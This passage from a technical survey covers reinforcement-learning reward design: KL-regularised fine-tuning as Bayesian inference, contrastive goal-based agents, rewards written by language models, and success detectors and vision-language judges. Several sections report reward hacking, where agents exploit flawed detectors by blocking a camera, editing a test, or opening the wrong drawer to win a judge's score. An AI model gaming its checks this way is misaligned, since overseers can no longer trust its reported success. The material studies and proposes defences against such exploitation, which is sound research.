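Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on making slow C++ programs faster. The reward for a rewritten program was its speed-up factor if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. The model trained with TailRL made more mistakes,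 but its average reward rose to 2.92, and its best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

An average of 2.92 is also much better than 1 in terms of expected reward, so GRPO and RLOO failed to maximise their own objective and got stuck at a local optimum, copying. This supports the view that the logarithm can help by changing how the policy learns, even when both objectives favour similar final behaviour.

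TailRL's advantage was smaller when good results were already common. In a maze task with graded rewards, TailRL, GRPO and RLOO performed similarly when the starting policy often found the shortest path. When the starting policy's success rate was closer to 0.01%, only TailRL and PKPO kept improving reliably, and TailRL did better than PKPO with a single attempt.

### Language models and their prior

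None of the MaxRL experiments on language models penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour. Their objective also rewards all correct answers equally, so a model that always gave the same correct solution to a problem would reach the maximum. Matching a posterior preserves variety because the prior determines how probability is divided among the correct answers.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to predict which texts people prefer, and the language model then maximises the predicted reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model π₀. The best policy for this objective gives each text x the probability

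π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence.

Suppose the original model gives three replies with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards are 1, 1.1 and 0. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the new probabilities are about 55%, 37% and 8%. With β = 0.1, they are about 38%, 62% and almost zero. Without a penalty, the model would always give the second reply, although it is barely better than the first. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. A perfect reward model would not prevent it, because expected reward is highest when the best reply has all the probability.

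If a text either meets the requirement or doesn't, as with never swearing, no graded reward is needed. The posterior assigns zero probability to texts that swear and keeps the relative probabilities of all others. This is the same calculation as inferring actions from an outcome, with the original language model as the action prior.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works more because it matches a target distribution than because it maximises reward. Maximising reward alone produces repetitive text, while an alternative that minimises a different divergence gives comparable results, even though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They also distinguish two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. They acknowledge that the reward model is still an imperfect stand-in for people's preferences and that the theory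 gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. But the proof that training approaches the posterior does not cover early stopping.

### Exploration and the meaning of "optimal"

O'Donoghue and colleagues object that control as inference ignores the agent's uncertainty, and their objection is partly about the word "posterior". Levine's framework produces a posterior over actions, but this posterior is generally not the probability that an action is best given what the agent has seen so far.

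Thompson sampling, a much older method, does use that probability. Before each attempt, the agent samples an environment according to how likely it thinks each one is, then follows the best policy for that environment. In the earlier example with one untested action, the agent would try that action in half of its attempts, instead of about one in 270, until it knew the reward.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, accept the objection and try to repair the framework. They define a state and action as optimal if the best policy would reach that state and choose that action there. The agent does not know the best policy, so it uses the probability that a state and action are optimal, given its experience.

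Their example is a chain of states. In each state, the agent can move right for a tiny penalty or leave with no penalty. The last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and this reward stays the same in every attempt. The agent has to reach the end once to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from Levine's framework, moves right with probability ½ in every state. In a chain of 20 states, it would take about 500,000 attempts on average to make all 19 moves in a row.

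The repaired inference accounts for how the agent got to its current state. Moving right is worthwhile only if the last reward is +1, so if the first move right was optimal, all the later ones must be too. A policy based on this inference moves right half the time in the first state and always after that, so it reaches the end in two attempts on average. If the agent instead calculated the probability that moving right is optimal separately in each state, it would be as slow as soft Q-learning.

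Calculating the exact probabilities is impractical for most tasks, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR, which favours actions with uncertain rewards. VAPOR reaches the end of the chain on the first attempt. The researchers prove a limit on how much reward the method loses while learning, and a version with neural networks also performed well on Atari games.

Tarbouriech and colleagues call Levine's use of exponentiated rewards "peculiar and arbitrary". That part of the objection does not apply to outcome-driven reinforcement learning, which derives its reward from the probability of a real event. The other part still applies, because ODAC trains a single dynamics model and does not track how uncertain that model is. Its objective therefore does not reward trying an action just to learn what it does. MaxRL has a similar limitation, since it gives more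 weight to rare successes but learns nothing from a task until the first one occurs.

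## Goal-based agents tested against hand-designed rewards

A designer who can write a workable reward function will give it up only if a goal-based agent does at least as well without one. Few experiments test whether such agents do. Most studies of contrastive agents compare them with methods that also learn from a sparse reward, and ODAC's comparison with hand-designed rewards covered only six tasks. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz et al., 2026) made a larger comparison on 18 tasks, mostly using reward functions written by the tasks' designers.

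### A contrastive critic inside PPO

Their algorithm, CPPO, modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for training in fast simulators. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from new attempts by the current policy and then discards them. It makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive, meaning its Q-value is higher than V, the average Q-value of the policy's actions in that state. To keep training stable, PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has changed by about 20% in one round.

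Ordinary PPO estimates advantages from rewards. CPPO instead uses a contrastive critic trained with InfoNCE, whose score is the negative distance between two representations:

Q(s, a) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

Suppose three actions have distances of 2, 3 and 5, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Then V is −2.9 and the advantages are 0.9, −0.1 and −2.1, so the policy shifts towards the first action. With continuous actions, CPPO cannot average over every action, so it uses a random sample, which adds noise.

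InfoNCE can add an arbitrary shift to the critic's output. Subtracting V removes the shift only if it is the same for every action in a state. If it differs between actions, the critic can still misrank them.

### Results on 18 tasks

Osman and colleagues ran every method with 10 random seeds per task and 80 million steps per run. The table compares CPPO with earlier contrastive methods, which learn off-policy. The scores are normalised averages over the middle half of the runs, so a score of 1 does not mean the agent always succeeds.

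| Tasks | Actions | CPPO | Earlier contrastive methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navix (4): finding a goal in a grid, in one task with a locked door | Discrete | 0.995 | 0.702 |
| SMAX (6): team battles modelled on StarCraft II | Discrete | 0.956 | 0.840 |
| Connector (4): drawing paths that do not cross | Discrete | 0.955 | 0.909 |
| JaxGCRL (3): a reaching arm and a four-legged robot | Continuous | 0.806 | 0.916 |
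| JaxNav (1): robots driving around obstacles | Continuous | 0.692 | 0.626 |

CPPO did about as well as PPO with a designed reward on Navix and SMAX, better on Connector, and worse on the continuous tasks. It matched or beat PPO on 12 of the 18 tasks. Since 14 of the 18 tasks have discrete actions, PPO must have done better on at least two of those as well.

Osman and colleagues suspect that CPPO falls behind in continuous control because of the noise in V, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence. The reward functions could also explain the gap. On Navix, PPO received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for each step and each collision with a wall, and it did equally well without the penalties. On Connector, an agent received 1 for completing its path and lost 0.03 for every other step, wherever it was. In the continuous tasks, by contrast, the agent received reward for being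 near the goal or moving towards it. CPPO therefore did worst relative to PPO where the designed rewards gave the most guidance, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of this guidance from the effect of the action type.

Nimonkar and colleagues had earlier found that contrastive teams easily beat IPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, when IPPO was rewarded only for winning. In the new SMAX experiments, half of IPPO's reward came from the balance of damage dealt and received, and it matched the contrastive teams. The two studies used different versions of the game, but much of the earlier lead probably came from removing this kind of reward shaping from IPPO.

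### More agents on larger grids

In Connector, each agent must draw a path from its start to its target without crossing another agent's path, and the team wins only if every agent succeeds. The contrastive team's advantage grew with grid size. The last column lists the success rate per agent that would produce these win rates if the agents succeeded independently.

| Grid | Agents | CPPO wins | PPO wins | Implied success per agent (CPPO, PPO) |
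|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 3 | about 91% | about 91% | 97%, 97% |
| 10×10 | 10 | 46.2% | 39.3% | 93%, 91% |
| 15×15 | 23 | 10.7% | 0.6% | 91%, 80% |

Real agents are not independent, because their paths block one another, but the calculation shows that a win rate exaggerates differences when all 23 agents have to succeed. CPPO won about 18 times as often on the largest grid, a ratio that a difference of about 11 percentage points in each agent's success rate could produce.

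Osman and colleagues offer two explanations. Longer paths require more bootstrapping, so errors build up, as in the combination lock. Successes also become rarer, so PPO's critic has little to learn from, but a contrastive critic can still learn which actions lead to which places. Another possible explanation is that CPPO's goal in Connector was a distance of zero between each agent and its target, whereas PPO's reward did not include distance. Running PPO with a distance reward on the largest grid would help distinguish these explanations.

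### Progress measures inside the goals

Several goals, like the distance in Connector, contain a measure of progress. In SMAX, the goal is to bring the enemy team's total health to zero. In JaxNav, as in Connector, it is to bring a distance to zero. For the Navix task with a locked door, the designers combined the key's distance from the door and the agent's distance from the goal into a score between 0 and 1. To write that score, they had to know that the agent must take the key to the door, which they would also need to know to shape a reward. Specifying this goal therefore took part of the work of designing a reward. In the other Navix tasks and in JaxGCRL, the goal is just a position.

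A progress score is safer in a goal than in a shaping reward, though, because the agent cannot collect it repeatedly. A contrastive critic estimates how likely the score is to reach 1, so if the critic is accurate, the agent gains nothing by circling between 0.5 and 0.6 or waiting at 0.9. Before the agent first succeeds, the critic's estimates are unreliable, and a bad score can still mislead the agent towards a dead-end state that scores 0.9. This slows learning but does not make the wrong behaviour optimal.

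To find out how much the choice of goal matters, Osman and colleagues trained PPO with seven rewards and CPPO with seven goals on two tasks.

| Task | Rewards | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Connector, 10×10 | Default; negative distance to target; 1 when an agent connects; 1 only when all agents are connected | Each agent's distance; the team's average distance; share of agents connected; coordinates of the target |
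| SMAX, 10 units | Winning plus damage; winning plus kills; winning only | Total enemy health; each enemy's health; share of visible enemies still alive |

On both tasks, the gap between the best and worst rewards was far larger than the gap between the best and worst goals. The researchers conclude that designing a goal is much more forgiving than designing a reward, and that even coarse goals work reasonably well. This partly answers the objection about hidden progress, because target coordinates do not directly give the distance to the target, and the share of agents connected does not change while an agent is on its way.

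However, none of the goals was as uninformative as the sparsest reward. That reward stayed at zero until all ten agents in Connector were connected, while the coarsest goal changed each time one of them connected. A goal equivalent to that reward would be a flag that switches from 0 to 1 when the whole team succeeds. Every state before the first win would then have the same flag, so the critic would have no differences to learn from. The test therefore shows that it matters little which measure of partial success the goal contains, but it doesn't show that a goal can work without such a measure. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, since their goals were plain observations of the finished task.

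### Sparse rewards against dense ones

Designers can also avoid shaping by using a sparse reward with an ordinary algorithm. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of asking a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target:

- a dense reward equal to the negative distance to the target, or 1 inside it;
- a reward of 1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere;
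- a penalty of 1 for each step until the arm reaches the target and almost stops, which ends the attempt.

SAC was trained 30 times with each reward. The dense reward led to the fastest learning, and the step penalty to the slowest and most erratic. But after training, the agents given the step penalty reached a large target about three times as fast as the others and a small one about twice as fast. They also stayed inside the target for longer, although they weren't rewarded for this. On the small target, they scored higher on the dense reward than agents trained to maximise it.

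Part of this advantage may come from how the attempts ended. Agents trained with the step penalty started a new attempt as soon as they succeeded, while the others spent the rest of a 1,000-step attempt near the target. The step-penalty agents therefore practised approaching the target more often. Requiring the arm to slow down also taught them to stop, which the other two rewards did not directly encourage.

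The step penalty works only if the untrained agent sometimes succeeds. To check this, Vasan and colleagues suggest letting an untrained policy act for 20,000 steps and counting how often it reaches the goal. They estimate that ten successes are enough. A shorter time limit can raise the count because it restarts a stuck agent sooner. A real robot arm that had to find a bean bag with its camera succeeded about 13 times with a limit of either 3 or 6 seconds, but only 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. Four real robots passed this check and learned their tasks from camera images in about one to four and a half hours of experience each. On the two robot arms, however, the final policies were only marginally faster than those trained with a dense reward.

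Later work includes cases on both sides of this condition. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly with a step penalty and a bonus at the end than with a dense reward, but reached the same performance. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025), two baseline methods for controlling robot hands failed with a sparse reward but succeeded 19% and 38% of the time with a manually designed dense reward.

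An agent can also pass the check because it has learned from demonstrations. *DenseReward* (2026) used PPO to further train a robot policy that had already learned from recorded examples. Adding a learned progress signal to the sparse success reward gave results competitive with or better than those from the sparse reward alone. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) reports that many recent robotics studies rely on sparse outcome rewards alone. This may be because they start from competent policies.

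### Rewards written by language models

Another remedy keeps the dense reward but has a language model write it. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's code, and asked it for 16 reward functions. They trained an agent on each one and measured how well the agent did the task. They then gave GPT-4 the best reward function, with a record of how the value of each term had changed during training, and asked it for 16 new versions. They ran five searches of five rounds each, for a total of 400 training runs per task.

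The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another). Eureka still needs a measure of success to choose between candidate rewards. For the two-handed tasks, this measure is a yes-or-no check, so the designer starts by stating an outcome here too. But Eureka uses the outcome to select a reward function instead of training the agent on it directly.

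Later methods mainly improve the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidate rewards in a tree and chooses which branch to extend, much as a chess program does. Scores are scaled so that 0 is training on the success measure itself and 1 is the expert's reward. With GPT-4o writing the rewards, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 over seven tasks and Eureka 2.00. However, one task, opening a cabinet, accounts for much of both averages because the expert's reward barely worked there. Without it, the averages fall to about 1.34 and 1.19.

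These searches are slow because testing each candidate takes a full training run, which can last hours. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, examined 684 candidates from a tree search and found that 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor influenced a later one. In their method, a language-model agent can look up every earlier result, including failures, and decides what to try next, but it cannot run or change the scoring program. With the same number of candidates, the method raised the success rate on ten two-handed tasks by 29.9% relative to the average of earlier methods. *R^2E* (2026), one of the latest successors, divides the search among models with different roles.

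A success measure can also leave something out, as the benchmark's reward for humanoid gaits did. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) set a simulated humanoid the task of pushing a package gently to a target. Eureka produced a reward function that made the humanoid throw the package there. Their method, RDA, also uses a model to review videos of the trained agent and revise the reward if the behaviour differs from the instructions. The table shows average success rates and, in brackets, how closely the behaviour followed the instructions on a scale from 0 to 1.

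| Reward | 12 tabletop tasks | 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.17 (0.28) | – |
| Dense, written by people | 0.74 (0.68) | 0.08 (0.25) |
| Eureka | 0.87 (0.87) | slightly above RDA (0.47) |
| RDA | 0.90 (0.95) | 0.42 (0.70) |

The scores in brackets may be biased in favour of RDA over Eureka. RDA selects rewards using one OpenAI model's judgement of the videos, and another OpenAI model then graded the results, so the two models may make the same mistakes.

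Language models also repeat familiar mistakes when they have only one try at writing a reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for grid tasks and trained PPO on them for 3,000 attempts, with ten seeds. One reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles. The researchers then gave the model short test results and a list of common errors, and asked it to revise its code up to three times.

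| Success rate (%) | Sparse | Written by people | Model, one try | Model, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3 | 100 | 58.3 | 97.6 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 29.2 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 63.1 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 23.3 |

Shaping helped a lot when the agent first had to find a key and open a door. It did not help in LavaGap or FourRooms, where the agent mainly had to navigate. Much of the gain from revision came from the list of errors. When the model received an equally detailed list before its first try, the remaining benefit of revision varied by task and model, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

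The sparse reward's poor result on DoorKey also depends on the amount of training. After 80 million steps on Navix, whose tasks include a 16×16 version of DoorKey, PPO did as well overall with a sparse reward as with the penalties. In a fast simulator, more training can sometimes replace shaping, but this is rarely an option on a real robot.

### Which tasks suit which method

These trials do not compare contrastive agents with rewards written by language models, so the choice between them depends mostly on what each method requires.

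If an untrained or pretrained policy sometimes reaches the goal, a sparse reward is the simplest option and may give the best final behaviour. A contrastive agent is more attractive when early success is very rare, as in the tasks of Liu and colleagues. In the CPPO results, the contrastive approach has its clearest advantage with discrete actions and large teams. It also avoids the hundreds of training runs that a search over reward functions can take.

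However, a contrastive agent must be able to compute a goal from each state, and some tasks do not fit this form. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* uses Craftax, a survival game with 512 goals such as owning a tool or standing next to a creature. Contrastive methods assume that each state corresponds to one goal, but a single state in Craftax can satisfy several.

PPO's lead over CPPO suggests that a dense reward still works better for continuous control when distance to the goal is a good measure of progress. A reward function is also the more natural choice when the task has no final state, such as running as fast as possible, or when it matters how the agent reaches the goal. A language model can write that reward if the designer has a fast simulator and a reliable way to score the result.

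## How an agent is told that the outcome has occurred

In a simulator, scoring an attempt can be easy because a line of code can read the position of a drawer. A real robot has only camera images and joint readings, and something has to determine from these whether the drawer is open. A success detector is any classifier, program or human judgement that does this. ODAC and the contrastive agents mostly do without one because their goal is itself an observation. Using an observation as the goal works less well for an outcome such as a folded shirt, which can look different every time.

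A detector can wrongly accept a failed attempt (a false positive) or reject a successful one (a false negative). False positives do the most damage early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the detector accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 45 successes and 95 failures, so about two thirds of the rewards go to failures.

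A detector can misjudge whether the outcome has occurred, and one can measure this error on a fixed set of recordings. Two more problems appear once an agent learns from the detector. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, including behaviour that the detector wrongly accepts, so mistakes can become more frequent even though the detector stays the same. The agent may also interfere with the observation, for example by blocking a camera or editing a test, and then even a detector that classifies its input perfectly gives the wrong answer.

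### A classifier for each task

The simplest learned detector is an image classifier for a single task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built around such classifiers. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 images of the completed task and 1,000 of other states. The classifier learns to distinguish the two, and the robot earns a reward only when the classifier labels the task complete.

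The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, but even a low error rate can reward many failed attempts. If a robot checks 100 images in each attempt and the classifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting success on each, 63% of failed attempts earn a reward at some point. Real errors cluster because consecutive images look alike, but the risk still grows with the number of checks. The researchers therefore collected extra examples of situations that the classifiers got wrong.

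HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task in the main comparison, including inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies that imitated people succeeded about 50% of the time on average. HIL-SERL's training began with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and on most tasks a person stood by to take over when the robot went wrong. This help limited the robot's opportunities to exploit the classifier, because the robot probably spent little time in situations unlike those in the classifier's training images.

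### Retraining the classifier on the agent's own states

An agent that explores without supervision soon reaches states that were not in the classifier's training data. Suppose the robot's hand is next to the handle in every example of an open door and somewhere else in every other image. A classifier can separate the two sets perfectly using only the hand's position. The robot then earns full reward by holding its hand next to the handle of a closed door.

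Fu and colleagues, who introduced the event queries, also proposed a remedy called VICE (variational inverse control with events). It starts from examples of success and repeats three steps:

1. The agent makes new attempts with its current policy.
2. The classifier trains to tell the examples of success from the states and actions in those attempts.
3. The policy trains on the updated classifier, using the backup or objective for the chosen query.

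If the robot learns to hold its hand next to the closed door, images of this enter the classifier's training data as negatives. The classifier then has to rely on another difference, such as the door's position.

The classifier has a particular form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / [p(s, a) + π(a | s)]

Here p is a learned model of the states and actions that go with success, and π is the policy's known probability of choosing the action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a | s). If p is 0.6 for an action that the policy chooses 20% of the time, D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. Once the policy chooses the action 60% of the time, D falls to 0.5 and the reward falls to zero. The agent therefore receives a learned log-probability plus a bonus for less likely actions, as in maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

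Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained to separate the same examples from states visited by a random policy. They also trained an agent on the true event, with a reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the final distance to the goal under the ALL query, averaged over five trials, with the spread in brackets.

| Task | Examples of success | Fixed classifier | VICE | True event |
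|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pushing a block, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

The Ant starts 3 metres from its goal and made little progress with the fixed classifier. Under the ANY query, it finished 3.93 metres away, farther than it began. One would expect this if the classifier gave high scores to states that merely differed from those a random policy visits.

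VICE also beat training on the true event in two of the three tasks, most clearly in pushing. The true event gives no reward until the block is in the goal region, while the learned probability can rise as the block approaches. On this task, VICE performed about as well as training on a hand-written reward based on the distances from the arm to the block and from the block to the goal. Computing that reward requires the block's position, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have.

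Retraining adds the agent's successes to the data as negatives, along with its failures. Once every attempt ends in success, an ordinary classifier can do no better than output ½ for both the examples and the attempts. Such a classifier can be useful during training, but it is a poor test of whether the robot has finished the job.

### Learning values directly from examples

VICE learns a reward and then a policy that maximises it. Recursive classification of examples (RCE), introduced in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021), does not learn a reward. It trains a single classifier to predict whether the agent will be in a successful state at some future time, weighting future times as the occupancy measure does.

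RCE adapts C-learning, which estimates the chance of reaching one particular state, to a whole set of successful states. The classifier C compares state-action pairs that lead to success with random pairs from the data. With suitable weights for the two groups, its odds equal the probability of future success:

C(s, a) / [1 − C(s, a)] = p(future success | s, a)

These odds obey a Bellman equation:

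odds(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(success | s) + γ · E[odds(s′, a′)]

Suppose a drawer stays open once the robot opens it, and γ = 0.9. The odds are 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 in the open state, 0.9 one step earlier, and 0.81 two steps earlier.

The designer never has to supply p(success | s). In each update, the classifier sees two kinds of data:

- a success example, paired with an action from the current policy, which it should label as positive, with a weight of 1 − γ;
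- a stored transition, which it should label as positive with a weight of γ times the odds at the next state, and as negative with a weight of 1.

For the last transition before the drawer opens, the positive weight is 0.9 and the negative weight is 1, so the best output is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, which corresponds to odds of 0.9. Leaving the overall frequency of success out of the loss multiplies all the odds by the same constant, so it does not change which action is best. As with VICE, the agent's own states serve as negatives, so a state from which it never gets near success loses value.

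Examples alone do not fully define the task, however. They show which states are common among successes, but not how often each state counts as a success. By Bayes' rule,

p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s)

where p(s) is how often the person who supplied the examples visits state s. The agent doesn't know p(s), so RCE uses the frequencies in the robot's own data. Eysenbach and colleagues describe how this can go wrong when a robot tidies objects onto shelves. Suppose 80% of a person's examples show the shelf at eye level and 20% show the bottom one, while the robot's data contain these states 5% and 20% of the time. The ratios are 0.8/0.05 = 16 and 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the robot values the high shelf 16 times as much, even though both shelves are fine and the high one is harder to reach.

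They also derive a cautious version that assumes the worst possible p(s). Its best policy matches the distribution of states it visits as closely as possible to that of the examples. In the tidying task, the robot would aim to use the two shelves in an 80 to 20 ratio. This protects it if some examples turn out to be wrong, but gives it less freedom to choose the easier option.

In seven simulated manipulation tasks, each with 200 examples of success, RCE did better than every earlier method in the comparison, including VICE. None of the others made any progress at picking an object out of a bin or hammering a nail. RCE also learned from images to reach for objects whose size changed between attempts, so the robot could not just copy one of the examples. But it struggled with image-based versions of the harder tasks. Its probability estimates were also poorly calibrated, so a high output can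 still guide the robot towards success but is not a reliable measure of the actual chance of success.

### Vision-language models as judges

Collecting examples for every new task takes time. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can instead score how well a robot in a video carried out a written instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 robot videos whose correct scores people had checked. The scores ranged from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

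OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. The least accurate model was off by 1.61. Errors differed greatly between settings. GPT-5's error was below 0.3 in one laboratory's recordings and almost 1.4 in another's.

The researchers also trained their own judge, RoboReward 8B, which had the lowest average error at 0.67. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so they created failures, in some cases by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. This is the reverse of hindsight relabelling, because it turns successes into failures. They also cut successful videos short. When a smaller version of the judge was trained without these artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

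Lee and colleagues then used the judges to train a real robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. The table shows its success rate over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward and the person could be partly luck, but the gap between the two models on the toy monkey task is too large to be luck. Gemini Robotics-ER barely helped, though its average error in the video test was 0.91, about a quarter of a point higher than RoboReward's. More accurate judges also generally led to better policies in simulation (correlation 0.83).

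In the simulations, robots also learned much more slowly from judges trained to give a yes-or-no verdict than from judges that scored progress. The progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal. A practical judge may therefore need both a stated outcome and a standard for what counts as halfway there, and setting that standard is close to designing a dense reward.

Judging is harder when the robot starts with random movements, because the judge must then score behaviour that no demonstrator would produce. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 tasks with no demonstrations or true rewards. The robot reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Gemini. RoboReward, which had worked well with a robot that already had some ability, led to almost no success outside one group of simulated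 tasks. But RoboReward scores only whole attempts, which gives a robot starting from scratch little guidance.

Schroeder and colleagues compared each judge's perceived success with the true success. With GPT-5 and Gemini as judges, most failures were due to reward hacking, with high perceived success and low true success. The judges missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects and gave credit for scenes that only resembled the goal, such as a gripper close to an object it had not picked up. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated nut-assembly task, where the judge's reward rose throughout training but the robot never completed the task.

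The SOLE-R1 judge led to at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks. Before scoring each step, it writes a short explanation of what has changed. Its training videos include mistakes, which the researchers created by inserting random movements into simulated demonstrations and playing parts of real videos backwards so that progress appeared to be undone. A version trained only on expert videos led to much more reward hacking. When the full version failed, it more often gave a low or flat score, which slows learning but does not teach the wrong behaviour.

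A simpler way to reduce false positives is to raise the judge's threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) accepts an attempt only if the model gives the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8, which led to far fewer false positives than asking for a plain yes or no. A stricter threshold usually rejects more real successes too, but it can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example with 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, suppose a stricter detector accepts 60% of the successes and 1% of the failures. It then accepts 30 successes and about ten failures, so about three quarters of the rewards are correct instead of one third.

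### When success and errors rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the HIL-SERL team) shows that true success can keep rising while training exploits a detector, so the exploitation can go unnoticed. In the main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it sometimes pulls out the upper one, which is already partly open. The robot was trained with several rewards, including one from Robometer, a recent vision-language judge. The table shows the starting rates and the changes in percentage points.

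| | Opens the middle drawer | Fails and opens the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both judges appeared to work when measured by success rate alone. The same policies behaved similarly on a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 8% before training and 10% after training with the completion signal.

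Robometer would also have passed a standard accuracy test, because most failures were easy to recognise. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but in 83% of the failures the robot had not opened the wrong drawer and had usually made little progress. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

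The posterior formula for a KL penalty of weight β explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. It scales each attempt's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. If every attempt received the average score for its type, a β of 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score above the average of the attempts they can replace.

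This suggests a test to run before training. The designer collects attempts from the initial policy, labels the outcomes and checks whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it competes with. The test's predictions were right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. In a task with two cubes, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead the policy to stack the wrong cube more often. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The test took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

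Weaker optimisation only slowed the growth in errors. When the robot could choose only among 24 fixed options, very strong optimisation made wrong-drawer failures dominate and success fall. Changing the reward worked. After each simulated attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction did not mention to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. This hid the movement of the wrong drawer, so the average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policy also worked better on the real robot.

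A blunter rule, which removed the reward whenever another object moved, did not work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

### People who label the result

People still usually judge whether a real robot has succeeded, and one label per attempt can be enough. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot's reward is −1 for each step, with a large penalty at the end if a person marks the attempt as a failure. With a penalty of 1,000, a 200-step attempt totals −200 if it succeeds and −1,200 if it fails.

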